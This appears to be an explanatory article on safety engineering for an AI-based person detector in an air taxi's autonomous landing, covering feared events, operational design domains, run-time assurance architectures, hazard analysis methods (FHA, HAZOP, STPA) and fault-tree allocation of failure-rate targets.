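# Feared Events and Safety Properties as the Basis for Monitoring an AI Component

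## What does it mean to monitor an AI component for safety?

An air taxi is a small aircraft meant to carry passengers over a city between landing sites called vertiports. To land by itself, it needs a way to check that nobody is standing on the landing pad. One option is to point a camera at the ground and pass the images to a neural network trained to detect people. If the network detects someone, the aircraft breaks off the approach and diverts to another vertiport. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew on a drone, with mannequins in place of people.

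The network is an AI component, meaning a trained model, together with the processing before and after it, that performs one function inside a larger system. A safety monitor is a separate component that runs alongside the model during operation, checks whether certain conditions hold, and triggers a response when one fails. Engineers use monitors when they cannot show in advance that the model is good enough, and they then have to decide which conditions to check. In safety engineering, they start with the harm the whole aircraft could do and consider the model only later.

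### Why testing is not enough

Aviation authorities ordinarily require evidence of safety before an aircraft flies. Developers write requirements for each piece of software and then show that the code meets them. This procedure suits neural networks poorly. For a network that detects people from the air, nobody writes down what a person looks like from above. Developers instead train the network on images in which annotators have marked the people. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that engineers can rarely trace why a network gave a particular answer, and that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.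 A network's confidence score is therefore a poor way to detect its errors.

Testing yields an error rate only for conditions like those in the test. Statistical training tends to raise accuracy on common cases by lowering it on rare ones, so a component with good average accuracy can still do badly on, say, a child lying down at dusk. At a working vertiport, the component will also eventually encounter something that no test image contained. Developers can add a detector for such novelties and test it on ones they have thought of. But this assumes that those novelties resemble the ones still to come, and, as the National Academies note, nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

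Formal proof would be stronger than testing, and *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) places monitoring between the two. A proof establishes that a desired property holds for every run that a mathematical model of the system allows, where a run is the full record of what the system does over time. Testing checks the property on runs that the testers picked, and a monitor checks it on the run now under way. Proof methods scale poorly to large networks and moving aircraft. Even with faster methods, it is not clear how to state formally that an image contains a person.

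A monitor therefore supports a much smaller claim than a proof does, and it does not make the model more accurate. But it allows a response during the flight itself.

### Systems, faults and boundaries

For the landing, the *system* is the whole aircraft, including the camera, the person detector, the landing logic and the flight controls. The *system boundary* is the line across which the aircraft affects its surroundings, which include the person on the pad. If engineers drew the boundary around the detector alone, the worst possible event would be a missing box on an image, but with the boundary around the aircraft, it is the aircraft coming down on somebody. This is a *feared event*, an event at the system boundary that, according to the safety analysis, must not happen or must stay sufficiently rare. Aviation engineers use a closely related term, *failure condition*, for a harmful state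 of the aircraft caused by failures.

Several steps separate a flaw in the detector from an injury on the pad, and dependability engineering has standard terms for them. A *fault* is a cause, either a defect or a disturbance. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A *failure* occurs when the wrong state reaches the output, so that the component no longer does its job. Suppose the training images contained hardly anyone in grey clothing on concrete. That gap is the fault, and it can lie dormant for years. Then a worker in grey overalls stands on the pad, and the network's internal score for "person" is too low. That low score is the error. The failure occurs when the network reports that the pad is empty.

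The chain then repeats one level up. The false report is now a fault in the landing system, the stored status "pad clear" is the error, and the descent towards an occupied pad is the failure. The feared event follows unless something interrupts the sequence. (Machine-learning papers tend to use "error" for any wrong prediction, which in this vocabulary is a failure of the component.)

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adopts the dependability field's division of faults by origin into development, physical and interaction faults. The gap in the training images is a development fault, a cracked lens would be a physical fault, and using the camera from a height its designers never intended is an interaction fault.

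That last example depends on knowing what the designers intended. The *operational design domain* (ODD) records this as the range of conditions under which the AI component is designed to work. DLR's ODD for its detector covered altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of the normal downward position. The aircraft as a whole had wider limits, from the ground to 100 m and up to 15 m/s. Outside the ODD, the evidence for the detector's performance no longer applies, though leaving the ODD is not in itself dangerous.

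A *safety property* is a condition on observable quantities that must hold throughout operation and whose violation a monitor can detect. With h for height above the ground and t for time, a simple one for the air taxi would be:

for every moment t since start-up, if the landing logic relies on an all-clear from the detector at t, then 20 m ≤ h(t) ≤ 50 m.

An altimeter and a terrain map are enough to check this property. It doesn't cover whether anyone is on the pad, which is what matters and is much harder to observe.

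### Two things to detect

Industry monitors AI models for two purposes, according to *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023). One is to detect any deviation from the model's expected behaviour, which the paper defines as the intent that engineers specified at system level and allocated to the model. The other is to detect precursors of feared events at the system boundary, using a predefined set of safety properties. A precursor is an observable condition that tends to come before the feared event, early enough for a response. Kaakai works at the French aerospace and defence company Thales, and the paper presents this as common industrial understanding without arguing for it. However, a monitor built for one purpose can entirely miss what the other is meant to detect.

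A model can deviate from its intended behaviour without bringing a feared event any closer. For example, DLR's detector processes up to 15 images a second. If it misses a person in one image but finds them in the next, the miss has no effect as long as the landing logic waits for a full second of images with no person detected before descending. Kaakai and Raffi hold that such harmless deviations are the normal case across a wide range of industrial applications, because the designers have already removed single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure alone leads to disaster. They base this on their own industrial experience, and it needs checking for an air taxi. If the camera is the only means of finding people on the pad, and nothing downstream filters the detector's output, the detector is a single point of failure.

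Kaakai and Raffi worry more about long failures than brief ones, because a long failure leaves time for another fault to combine with it. An accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two. At 15 images a second, a detector that is right 99% of the time could produce one bad image roughly every seven seconds, or it could work perfectly for 99 minutes and then fail for a full minute. The second pattern is far more dangerous, and there is reason to expect something like it, because consecutive video images show nearly the same scene, so whatever makes the network fail on one will probably make it fail on the next.

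False alarms are also mostly harmless deviations. If the detector reports a person on an empty pad, the aircraft cannot land there automatically. Torens and colleagues do not count this as immediately unsafe as long as the aircraft can hover, divert or call on a pilot, but they do count a missed person as immediately unsafe. They add that enough false detections, or false detections at several sites at once, could leave the aircraft without alternatives, and that an attacker might cause false detections on purpose.

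Conversely, harm can follow even when a model meets its specification. Suppose a hypothetical air taxi has the same limits as DLR's drone. At 30 m, its detector correctly reports an empty pad, and the aircraft descends. When it reaches 12 m, a mechanic walks onto the pad. The detector reports nothing, and the aircraft lands on the mechanic. The detector has still met its specification, which does not require it to detect people from 12 m.

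A monitor that only compares the detector with its allocated behaviour would find no deviation here. A monitor for precursors might detect one, for instance if a laser scanner registers something moving towards the pad during the descent. The altitude property from the previous section would flag any reliance on the detector below 20 m, but every landing passes through the last 20 m, so the alarm would go off every time, whether or not the mechanic was there. The defect is that no component has the job of watching the pad during the final descent, and engineers can only find that by looking at the aircraft as a whole.

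### Monitor, switch and fallback

Detecting a problem is useful only if the aircraft can do something about it. The usual arrangement in aviation is run-time assurance. The international standards organisation ASTM sets it out for unmanned aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM calls the part that could not be assured by the normal route, such as a neural network, the complex function. The designer adds a safety monitor, a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe without the complex function, and a switch that passes on the output of either function. An input manager checks incoming data before the monitor uses them.

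All these surrounding parts must pass conventional assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the level of assurance that the complex function's job would demand. If finding people on the pad is safety-critical, the monitor has to meet safety-critical standards even though the network cannot.

Under the standard, the monitor disengages the complex function when that function "is not operating correctly, or is driving the system to an unsafe state". These two conditions nearly match the two aims that Kaakai and Raffi give, so the division is not unique to them.

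The designer sets two limits. The outer limit encloses the states in which the aircraft is safe, and crossing it means that the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the threshold at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch over and complete the recovery. For the air taxi, the monitor must trigger while there is still enough height to stop the descent and climb away. A wider gap gives more time but causes more false alarms, and ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate. It also advises them not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed complex function.

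The protection has a definite extent. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of operating conditions in which each available monitor has been shown to detect misbehaviour, and R₁, R₂ and so on the sets in which each recovery function has been shown to work. The arrangement then covers

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

that is, the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work. Outside that region the designer must develop something new or forbid the operation. An air taxi with too little battery left to reach another vertiport is outside it, however good its monitor, if diverting is the only recovery it has. It should not have begun the approach.

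The idea is older than the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a simple, high-assurance controller protects a more capable one that engineers trust less. Schirmer notes that its original purpose was to let engineers safely update a running controller. The complex function does not have to be software. Some US Air Force F-16s carry an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and ASTM uses such systems as a worked example, treating the pilot as the unassured function.

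Torens and colleagues observe that most applications of this scheme concern controllers. In those, the switch replaces one steering command with another. A person detector needs more care, because if the switch simply blocks its output, the landing logic receives no detections, just as it would if the pad were empty. The fallback therefore has to treat a missing output as a possible person. In DLR's design, the switch marks the detections as trustworthy only when the flight conditions and the image both pass their checks. Otherwise, the proposed response is to disable the automatic landing and hand control to a human pilot, although the monitor was not connected to the autopilot in the flight tests.

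### From feared event to response

Dario and colleagues describe safety properties as the product of system-level safety analysis, which domain experts then formalise. Much of the research on monitoring machine learning has started somewhere else. Ferreira and colleagues found that many studies concentrate on techniques for detecting unsafe predictions and give less attention to where a monitor's requirements come from. A monitor built that way can be very good at spotting unusual images without anyone knowing which harm it prevents. Starting from the harm gives a chain of five links, here for the air taxi:

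1. The feared event: the aircraft comes down on a person on the landing pad.
2. The allocated behaviour: the detector must report anyone on the pad, from heights of 20 to 50 m and within the rest of its ODD.
3. The safety property: the aircraft never continues a descent on the strength of an all-clear given outside those conditions.
4. The measurable condition: height, speed, camera angle and image quality all stay within set limits while the landing logic is using the detector.
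5. The response: the landing logic treats the pad as occupied, and the aircraft climbs away and diverts or hands control to a pilot.

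## How are feared events defined at a system's boundary?

"Feared event" is a literal translation of *événement redouté*, a term French engineers use with fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram with a single unwanted event, the top event, at the top and the combinations of failures and conditions that could cause it below. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) traces the method to Bell Laboratories and the US Air Force, which developed it in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident.

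Lecture notes from the Université de M'sila define the *événement redouté* as the undesirable event whose causes the analyst seeks, with exactly one per tree. This definition doesn't specify which event to choose. In ASN's *RFS 2002-1* (2002), a French nuclear safety rule, the choice depends on the type of study, while Institut Mines-Télécom's *Sureté de fonctionnement* (2019) uses the term for the harmful incident itself. In chemical plants, it can be a loss of containment, which happens before anyone comes to harm. Iddir (2014), in *Hazard studies*, insists on precise wording because it guides the search for causes. For the air taxi, "the landing function reports a clear pad while a person is standing on it" gives analysts a more specific starting point than "detection problem".

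### Failure conditions, hazards and hazardous events

Kaakai and Raffi equate feared events with aviation's failure conditions. This is acceptable for most purposes, but industries' terms differ in which events they include.

A failure condition must result from failures or errors, though weather or other outside circumstances may make it worse. Rail engineers use the term *hazard*, which CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, defines as a "condition that can lead to an accident". A hazard can exist without any failure. The same standard defines an *accident* as an unintended event or series of events that results in harm. Carmakers use the term *hazardous event*, which ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines as a hazard combined with an operational situation. Sudden braking on a motorway and sudden braking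 in a car park are therefore separate hazardous events.

By the rail definitions, the aircraft coming down on a person is an accident. The hazard is the state just before, when the aircraft is descending towards an occupied pad. Pumfrey found that engineers often confuse the two. In an exercise about a level crossing, most participants first named the collision of a train and a road vehicle as the hazard, although the harm has already happened by then. Either can be the top event of a fault tree, but a monitor has to detect the hazard.

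Pumfrey offers two rough tests for how far along the chain to look. A hazard is often the last state from which the system can still reach either safety or an accident. From that state, ordinary events are usually enough to cause the accident, with nothing else going wrong. Oil on a staircase meets the second test because someone only has to walk down without looking, and so does a descent towards an occupied pad, because the aircraft only has to continue. Pumfrey concedes that the choice is partly a matter of management, since engineers pick hazards that they can describe clearly, assign to somebody and keep to a workable number.

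### One system's hazard is another system's cause

The rail standards place a hazard at the boundary of a particular system, so its location also depends on which system the engineers are analysing. SIST's *EN 50126-2* (2018), the Slovenian edition of the general rail safety standard, therefore gives guidance on identifying the system's interfaces for the risk analysis. A hazard at the boundary of a subsystem counts as a cause when engineers analyse the system above it. EN 50129 has a diagram of this rule, which Jovicic (2009) reproduces for the EU's rail agency in *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools*.

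Acmena's *What is a hazard* gives the example of a cleaning system with one subsystem that washes the floor and another that dries and finishes it. The washing subsystem has the hazard "wet floor", and the drying subsystem has the hazard "area not isolated". For the whole cleaning system, these are two causes of a single hazard, a wet floor that is open to the public.

The air taxi has at least three boundaries of this kind:

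| Boundary drawn around | Feared event at that boundary | What it is for the next system up |
|---|---|---|
| The person detector | The model misses a person on the pad | A possible cause of a false all-clear |
| The landing function | The function reports an occupied pad as clear | A possible cause of a descent onto someone |
| The aircraft | The aircraft descends onto someone | A possible cause of injury at the vertiport |

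The team responsible for each row can reasonably treat its own entry as the feared event, but it would be a mistake to give a missed person in one image the severity of a death without checking what happens between the two. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) counts a model's wrong output as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not sufficiently compensate for it, so that an unsafe action can follow. Because the landing logic waits one second, a single missed image does not meet this definition, but a miss that lasts the whole second does.

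The boundary can also be widened to include the vertiport. To the vertiport's operator, an aircraft landing on an occupied pad is one of several ways people could get hurt, and the operator has safeguards that the aircraft lacks, such as a locked gate.

Drawing the line also settles who has to do what. CENELEC's *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* (2001) defines the interface between a railway and its signalling system by a list of hazards, each with a tolerable rate. The railway authority draws up the list and sets the rates. The supplier then designs the system and analyses what could cause each hazard. The authority may need to do its part only once, whereas the supplier must repeat the causal analysis for every new architecture. By the same logic, replacing the air taxi's neural network with a different one means redoing the search for causes, while the feared events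 at the aircraft's boundary mostly stay as they were. (A new design can bring hazards of its own, and those go on the list.)

The wording of a hazard can sharply limit responsibility. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises train speed, and EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022) gives its core hazard as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". Read literally, this excludes the case in which ETCS correctly enforces a wrong speed limit that it was given. The train may still crash, but responsibility for the hazard then lies with whoever supplied the limit. This wording is fair to the ETCS supplier, but it is dangerous for everyone else unless another organisation includes the wrong limit in its own list of hazards.

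### Functional hazard assessment

Civil aircraft developers usually begin with a functional hazard assessment. ARP4761A, a guide from the engineering society SAE International, describes it as part of the wider safety assessment process. Engineers carry it out first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. They list the functions, without regard to the hardware or software that will perform them. They consider how each function could stop, with or without a warning, or give a wrong result. For each phase of flight, they then work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people involved, and assign a severity class.

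One function of the air taxi is to establish whether the pad is clear before landing. An assessment would produce at least four failure conditions:

- The function stops and the aircraft registers the loss. It diverts, which is a nuisance if the battery is full and an emergency if it is nearly empty.
- The function stops without warning and the last answer, "clear", stays in place.
- The function reports an occupied pad as clear.
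- The function reports a clear pad as occupied, and the aircraft diverts for no reason.

The second and third entries can both end with the aircraft descending onto someone. Comparing them with the first shows monitor designers how much danger comes from the aircraft not detecting that it has lost the function.

The method depends heavily on the list of functions. If the list omits "keep watching the pad during the last 20 m", analysts won't consider how that function could fail, and they will miss the case where a mechanic walks onto the pad during the final descent.

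### Severity classes and their targets

Aviation engineers did not always attach a probability to each failure. IGTL's *Report on safety critical components* (2017) describes an older rule, the single-fault criterion, under which a system must still do its job after any one component fails. The report's main objection is that the rule takes no account of how often failures happen. Current certification guidance for large aeroplanes adds a frequency target to each severity class, roughly as follows:

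| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means once in a billion flight hours. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, so the older rule still applies at the highest severity level.

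These descriptions mostly concern the people on board, and it is not obvious which class fits a single bystander killed on the pad. The choice changes the target failure rate by a factor of 100. Suppose someone is on the pad in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, and the detector misses them for long enough to matter in 1 of every 10,000 such cases. If the two events are independent, the aircraft descends towards an occupied pad once in 10 million approaches. At three landings per flight hour, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is three times the target for a hazardous failure condition and 300 times the target for a catastrophic one. The true rate could be higher, because the two events are probably not independent. The people most often on a pad are maintenance workers, and a network that is bad at detecting people in grey overalls will miss these workers in particular.

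Other industries define the classes differently. *What is System Safety?*, an introductory text, notes that in official road statistics, some OECD countries count anyone who dies within 30 days of the accident as a road death, while others count only those who die within 24 hours. Under ISO 26262, carmakers assign one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, A to D, based on severity, how often the driving situation arises, and how well a driver could control it. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, explain that the higher levels set failure-rate limits for hardware but not for software. For software, the level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and verify it.

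The severity of a component's failure also depends on how much credit engineers give to protections outside its boundary. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) treats functions with and without such protections separately. In Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), engineers from train makers and national railways examined three modules of an automated train and found that their failures could lead to accidents with multiple deaths. The engineers then checked how well existing protections, such as an independent system that prevents overspeeding, would work without a driver, and credited them accordingly. The designers had assumed that the driving module needed only "basic integrity", the least demanding level, which EN 50129 reserves for functions with a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher.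 Even after crediting the protections, the engineers could not confirm that basic integrity was enough.

An earlier project had raised safety concerns about the same module. According to Europe's Rail, the project's analysts did little more than give the designers their list of hazards, and some of the gaps remained in the next version of the requirements.

### HAZOP

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides the system into parts and chooses an attribute of each, such as the flow in a pipe. The team combines the attribute with guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", and works out what each combination could mean. Some combinations mean nothing, and *What is System Safety?* gives the example of "early" flow in a pipe, which seems to have no sensible reading. For each meaningful combination, the team records causes,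 consequences and remedies.

Engineers can apply the guide words to a model of a system before anyone has built it. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, did this for an airport robot that measures runway lamps, using diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. One of them showed the sequence of steps in a measurement mission. For the air taxi, the obvious candidate is the report on the pad that the landing logic receives:

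| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No report arrives | The logic mistakes silence for a clear pad |
| Part of | The report covers only part of the pad | The aircraft descends beside someone at the edge |
| Other than | The network labels a crouching worker as baggage | The aircraft descends onto the worker |
| Where else | The report describes the neighbouring pad | The aircraft descends onto someone |
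| Early | The all-clear comes before a mechanic walks on | The aircraft descends onto the mechanic |
| Late | The detection arrives when the aircraft is very low | The aircraft can no longer climb away |
| More | The report includes people who are not there | The aircraft diverts until its battery runs low |

Functional hazard assessment would put most of these under "wrong result". HAZOP separates them, which matters because they need different monitors. A check on image quality, for example, would not catch a sharp picture of the wrong pad. However, HAZOP produces a great many combinations, and the team can examine only the flows that someone has drawn.

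### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025) lists its four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the system-level hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Third, they look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Fourth, they look for scenarios that could produce those unsafe actions.

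For the air taxi, the loss is the death or injury of a person on the ground, and the hazard is that the aircraft descends towards someone. The landing logic controls the descent, with feedback from the detector and the altimeter. Its two main control actions are to continue the descent and to abort it. STPA analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe: the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Here that gives:

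- The logic continues the descent while someone is on the pad or walking towards it.
- The logic does not abort when someone steps onto the pad below 20 m.
- The logic aborts when the aircraft is too low to climb away.
- The logic breaks off an abort and resumes the descent because a worker has crouched behind a trolley.

The last step is to explain how each could happen. In the second case, the logic still holds the status "clear" from the check at 20 m and receives no feedback after that. Analysts who include the vertiport staff in the diagram might find another scenario, in which a controller believes the aircraft has diverted and sends a cleaner onto the pad.

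The "early" row in the HAZOP table describes the same mechanic, so HAZOP can also find that gap. But the HAZOP team has to imagine that an all-clear could come too early, whereas STPA requires the analyst to ask what information the landing logic has at 12 m. The cleaner's case is harder to find with a HAZOP of the detector's output, because the misunderstanding is between the vertiport and the aircraft. Functional hazard assessment is the weakest of the three at finding either case, but it is the one that leads directly to a severity class and a target.

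### Harm without failure

Tonk and colleagues argue that traditional methods such as fault trees, which deal with component failures and simple combinations of them, are inadequate for automated systems in which people and machines interact in complicated ways. The underlying point is that a system can be dangerous even when nothing in it has failed. *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car travelling too fast for the conditions.

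Scholz and colleagues explain that the car industry uses ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for harm from a system that works as designed but whose design has limits. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose such a limit. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen over. Masson reports that the robot could not detect him. If its makers never designed it to detect a child lying on the ground, the collision could have happened without a malfunction, and the fallen child was the triggering condition. For a neural network, it can be unclear which standard applies, because a wrong answer often has no single identifiable cause.

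Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "failure", as defenders of the older methods can point out. By Pumfrey's definition, any departure from what the designers intended is a failure, so the unwatched last 20 m is a failure of the design. Others, particularly in the United States, measure failure against the specification, so a system that meets a bad specification has not failed. Under either definition, a team that goes through a list of components and asks how each could break has no step that would reveal the gap.

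STPA has weaknesses too. Tonk and colleagues stress that the quality of an analysis is limited by the quality of its control structure, and that analysts of autonomous systems often lack the details they need to draw one. In their paper, they draw this structure for semi-automated trains but leave the unsafe control actions for later work. STPA also produces no probabilities, so engineers who must meet a target of 10⁻⁹ still need a fault tree or a similar method.

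Fault trees let analysts calculate the probability of the top event, but this advantage is limited. Analysts multiply the probabilities of causes that must occur together and, as an approximation for rare events, add those of alternative causes. The multiplication is valid only if the causes are independent. *What is System Safety?* mentions well-known cases in which analysts concluded that a failure was unlikely to happen once in the lifetime of the universe, and it then began to happen regularly. It also says that fault trees suit digital systems poorly, because program logic can go wrong in almost countless ways. It seems sensible to use HAZOP or STPA to find the feared events for an AI component, and to treat any rate from a fault tree as a rough estimate.

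There is little direct evidence about which method works best on AI-based systems. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended HAZOP and tried it on an underwater robot that uses a vision model to find its dock. They applied guide words to the whole robot, to the process of developing the model, and to the model's internal layers. At the level of the robot, one hazard was an erratic trajectory, which could occur when the model received no camera data. The analysis at this level also identified misclassification as a cause, but it did not identify remedies in the model's training because it did not cover labelling or data collection. The analysis of the development process did cover them, and it traced low accuracy to labelling mistakes and missing data. Qi and colleagues call such findings "latent hazards" because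 they cannot lead directly to an accident, which is consistent with defining hazards at the system's boundary.

This is a case study of one robot by the people who devised the method. It makes a good case that a HAZOP of the whole system misses causes that lie in training. It provides much less evidence on whether the extension finds more feared events, because the extension mostly adds causes of events already on the list. To find that out, separate teams would have to analyse the same AI-based system with different methods and compare what each had missed.

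## How is intended behaviour allocated to an AI model?

The feared events in the safety analysis concern the whole aircraft, so the people who train the person detector cannot work from them directly. For example, they cannot train or test the detector against "The aircraft must not descend onto anyone." Somebody first has to decide which parts of that requirement the detector is responsible for and which belong to the landing logic, the monitor and the vertiport's staff. Engineers call this *allocation*, which means assigning a system-level function or safety requirement to a particular component.

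### From the aircraft to the model

Civil aircraft developers allocate requirements according to ARP4754B, a guide from SAE International that also has a European edition, ED-79B. They write requirements for the functions of the aircraft, break these down into requirements for each system, and break those down again for each item of software or hardware. Testing then goes the other way, from the items back up to the aircraft. For the air taxi, the way down might look like this:

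1. Aircraft: never continue a descent towards an occupied pad.
2. Landing system: establish that the pad is clear before going below 20 m, keep checking until touchdown, and abort if either check fails.
3. Detector: report every person on the pad in images taken from 20 to 50 m.

The detector's requirement covers only part of the landing system's requirement. The landing logic has to decide whether to abort, and something other than the detector has to watch the pad during the last 20 m. A reviewer can find parts that have been left out by checking whether the component requirements together are enough to meet the system requirement. They were not enough in the case of the mechanic who walks onto the pad when the aircraft is at 12 m.

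With ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement into the code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, explains that the trace stops at a neural network because training produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the function needs. The draft standard therefore treats the model and its data processing as one entity, called a *machine learning constituent*. The conventional process applies down to the boundary of this constituent, and a new process applies inside it.

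The requirement at the boundary must then contain everything the aircraft needs from the model. For the detector, it could have five parts. The operating ranges and image rate below are DLR's, and the other figures are invented.

| Part | Requirement on the detector |
|---|---|
| Function | Report every person on the pad |
| Operating conditions | 20 to 50 m altitude, up to 10 m/s, camera within 10 degrees of its normal position, daylight |
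| Performance | Find a visible person in at least 99% of images, at 15 images a second |
| Tolerable errors | Misses shorter than one second, and a false alarm in at most 1 of 200 approaches |
| Failure rate | Miss someone for a full second in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches to an occupied pad |

Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* suggests that safety objectives can cap a model's worst credible error. This works well for a model that estimates height above the ground, where an error of 1 m might be acceptable but 10 m would not. Whether somebody is on the pad is a yes-or-no question, so the requirement for the detector can only limit how often it misses people and for how long.

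Designers also choose how big a job to give the model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) recommends making it as small as possible. The report is a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. In its designs, the network processes single images, and conventional software handles whatever depends on time, such as following an object from one image to the next. The air taxi has the same division, since the landing logic, rather than the network, waits. This division makes the network easier to test, but a requirement on single images cannot limit how long a miss lasts, so someone has to write that limit at system level.

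### Narrowing the operating conditions

EASA, whose definitions Torens and colleagues quote, separates two sets of operating conditions. The *operational domain* (OD) applies to the whole AI-based system, and the ODD applies to the model with its processing. (Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, which causes confusion when the two industries compare notes.) DLR's ranges for its drone show how much narrower the ODD can be:

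| Parameter | Aircraft (OD) | Detector (ODD) | Why the detector's range is narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | The team planned its images for these heights; from higher up, a person covers fewer pixels |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Speed can blur images, and early tests up to 10 m/s gave clear ones |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Tilt changes how a person looks, and the team expected about this much from speeding up and slowing down |

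If these three parameters are the sides of a box, the ODD fills about 4% of the OD's volume. An aircraft does not spend its time evenly across the box, so the detector may be usable for far more than 4% of a flight. Something must still be responsible for each part of the OD outside the ODD. Above 50 m, the landing logic can wait. Above 10 m/s, the aircraft can slow down. The region below 20 m is harder to handle, and the designers need another sensor, a model trained for low altitudes, or a guarantee from the vertiport that nobody can enter.

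Torens and colleagues set their ranges from the available training data and engineering judgement, so their ODD partly describes which images the team had. Thales recommends that engineers refine the system's operating conditions downwards while data specialists work upwards from the data. If the two don't meet, the team has to collect more data, change the aircraft's procedures or assign the uncovered conditions to something else, because simply changing the ODD's limits on paper would be the easiest option but the worst.

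Under EASA's definition, an ODD includes the range of each parameter, the distribution of values within that range, and any dependencies between parameters. If 95% of the training images came from above 40 m, a landing check at 22 m would be within the range, but little evidence would support it. A lower speed limit at dusk would be a dependency, because the camera then needs a longer exposure and its images blur more easily.

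EASA does not prescribe how to derive an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a procedure. Developers first describe the intended operation from the users' point of view, then define the OD with a structured list of attributes covering scenery, environment and moving objects. Next, they break the system down into functions, derive the model's ODD from the results, and use that ODD to choose the model's inputs. The procedure was tried on pyCASX, a collision avoidance system in which neural networks compress large tables of precalculated data, and produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use.

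More detail is useful, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. pyCASX is an easy case in that engineers can check the network against a table that already contains the right answer for every entry, whereas no such table exists for every image of a landing pad.

### Dividing a target with a fault tree

Engineers derive the failure rate in the detector's requirement from the target rate for the feared event. Suppose the air taxi's engineers classify a descent onto a person as hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. At three landings an hour, this allows about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. The engineers draw a fault tree with the descent at the top and three alternative paths to it, then multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results. All the probabilities here are invented.

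| Path to a descent onto a person | Calculation | Per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the pad during the check, the detector misses them for a full second, and the monitor raises no alarm | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Someone walks on during the last 20 m, and a laser scanner misses them | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Someone is on the pad, the detector reports them, and the abort fails | 10⁻³ × 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
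| Total | | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The tree sets a numerical target for each party. The detector is allowed to miss someone for a full second in 1 of 10,000 approaches to an occupied pad, and the monitor must catch four out of five of those misses. The vertiport must keep people off the pad in 999 of 1,000 approaches. If its gate breaks and people are on the pad ten times as often, the aircraft fails to meet its target even though the detector is as good as before. The detector's developers would have no way of noticing this, so the written allocation must include the assumption about the gate.

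The monitor's figure of 0.2 is the easiest one to get wrong. It is the probability that the monitor stays silent when the detector has missed someone, which can be much higher than the monitor's average failure rate if both have trouble with the same images. If this probability is 0.9, the total rises to about three times the target.

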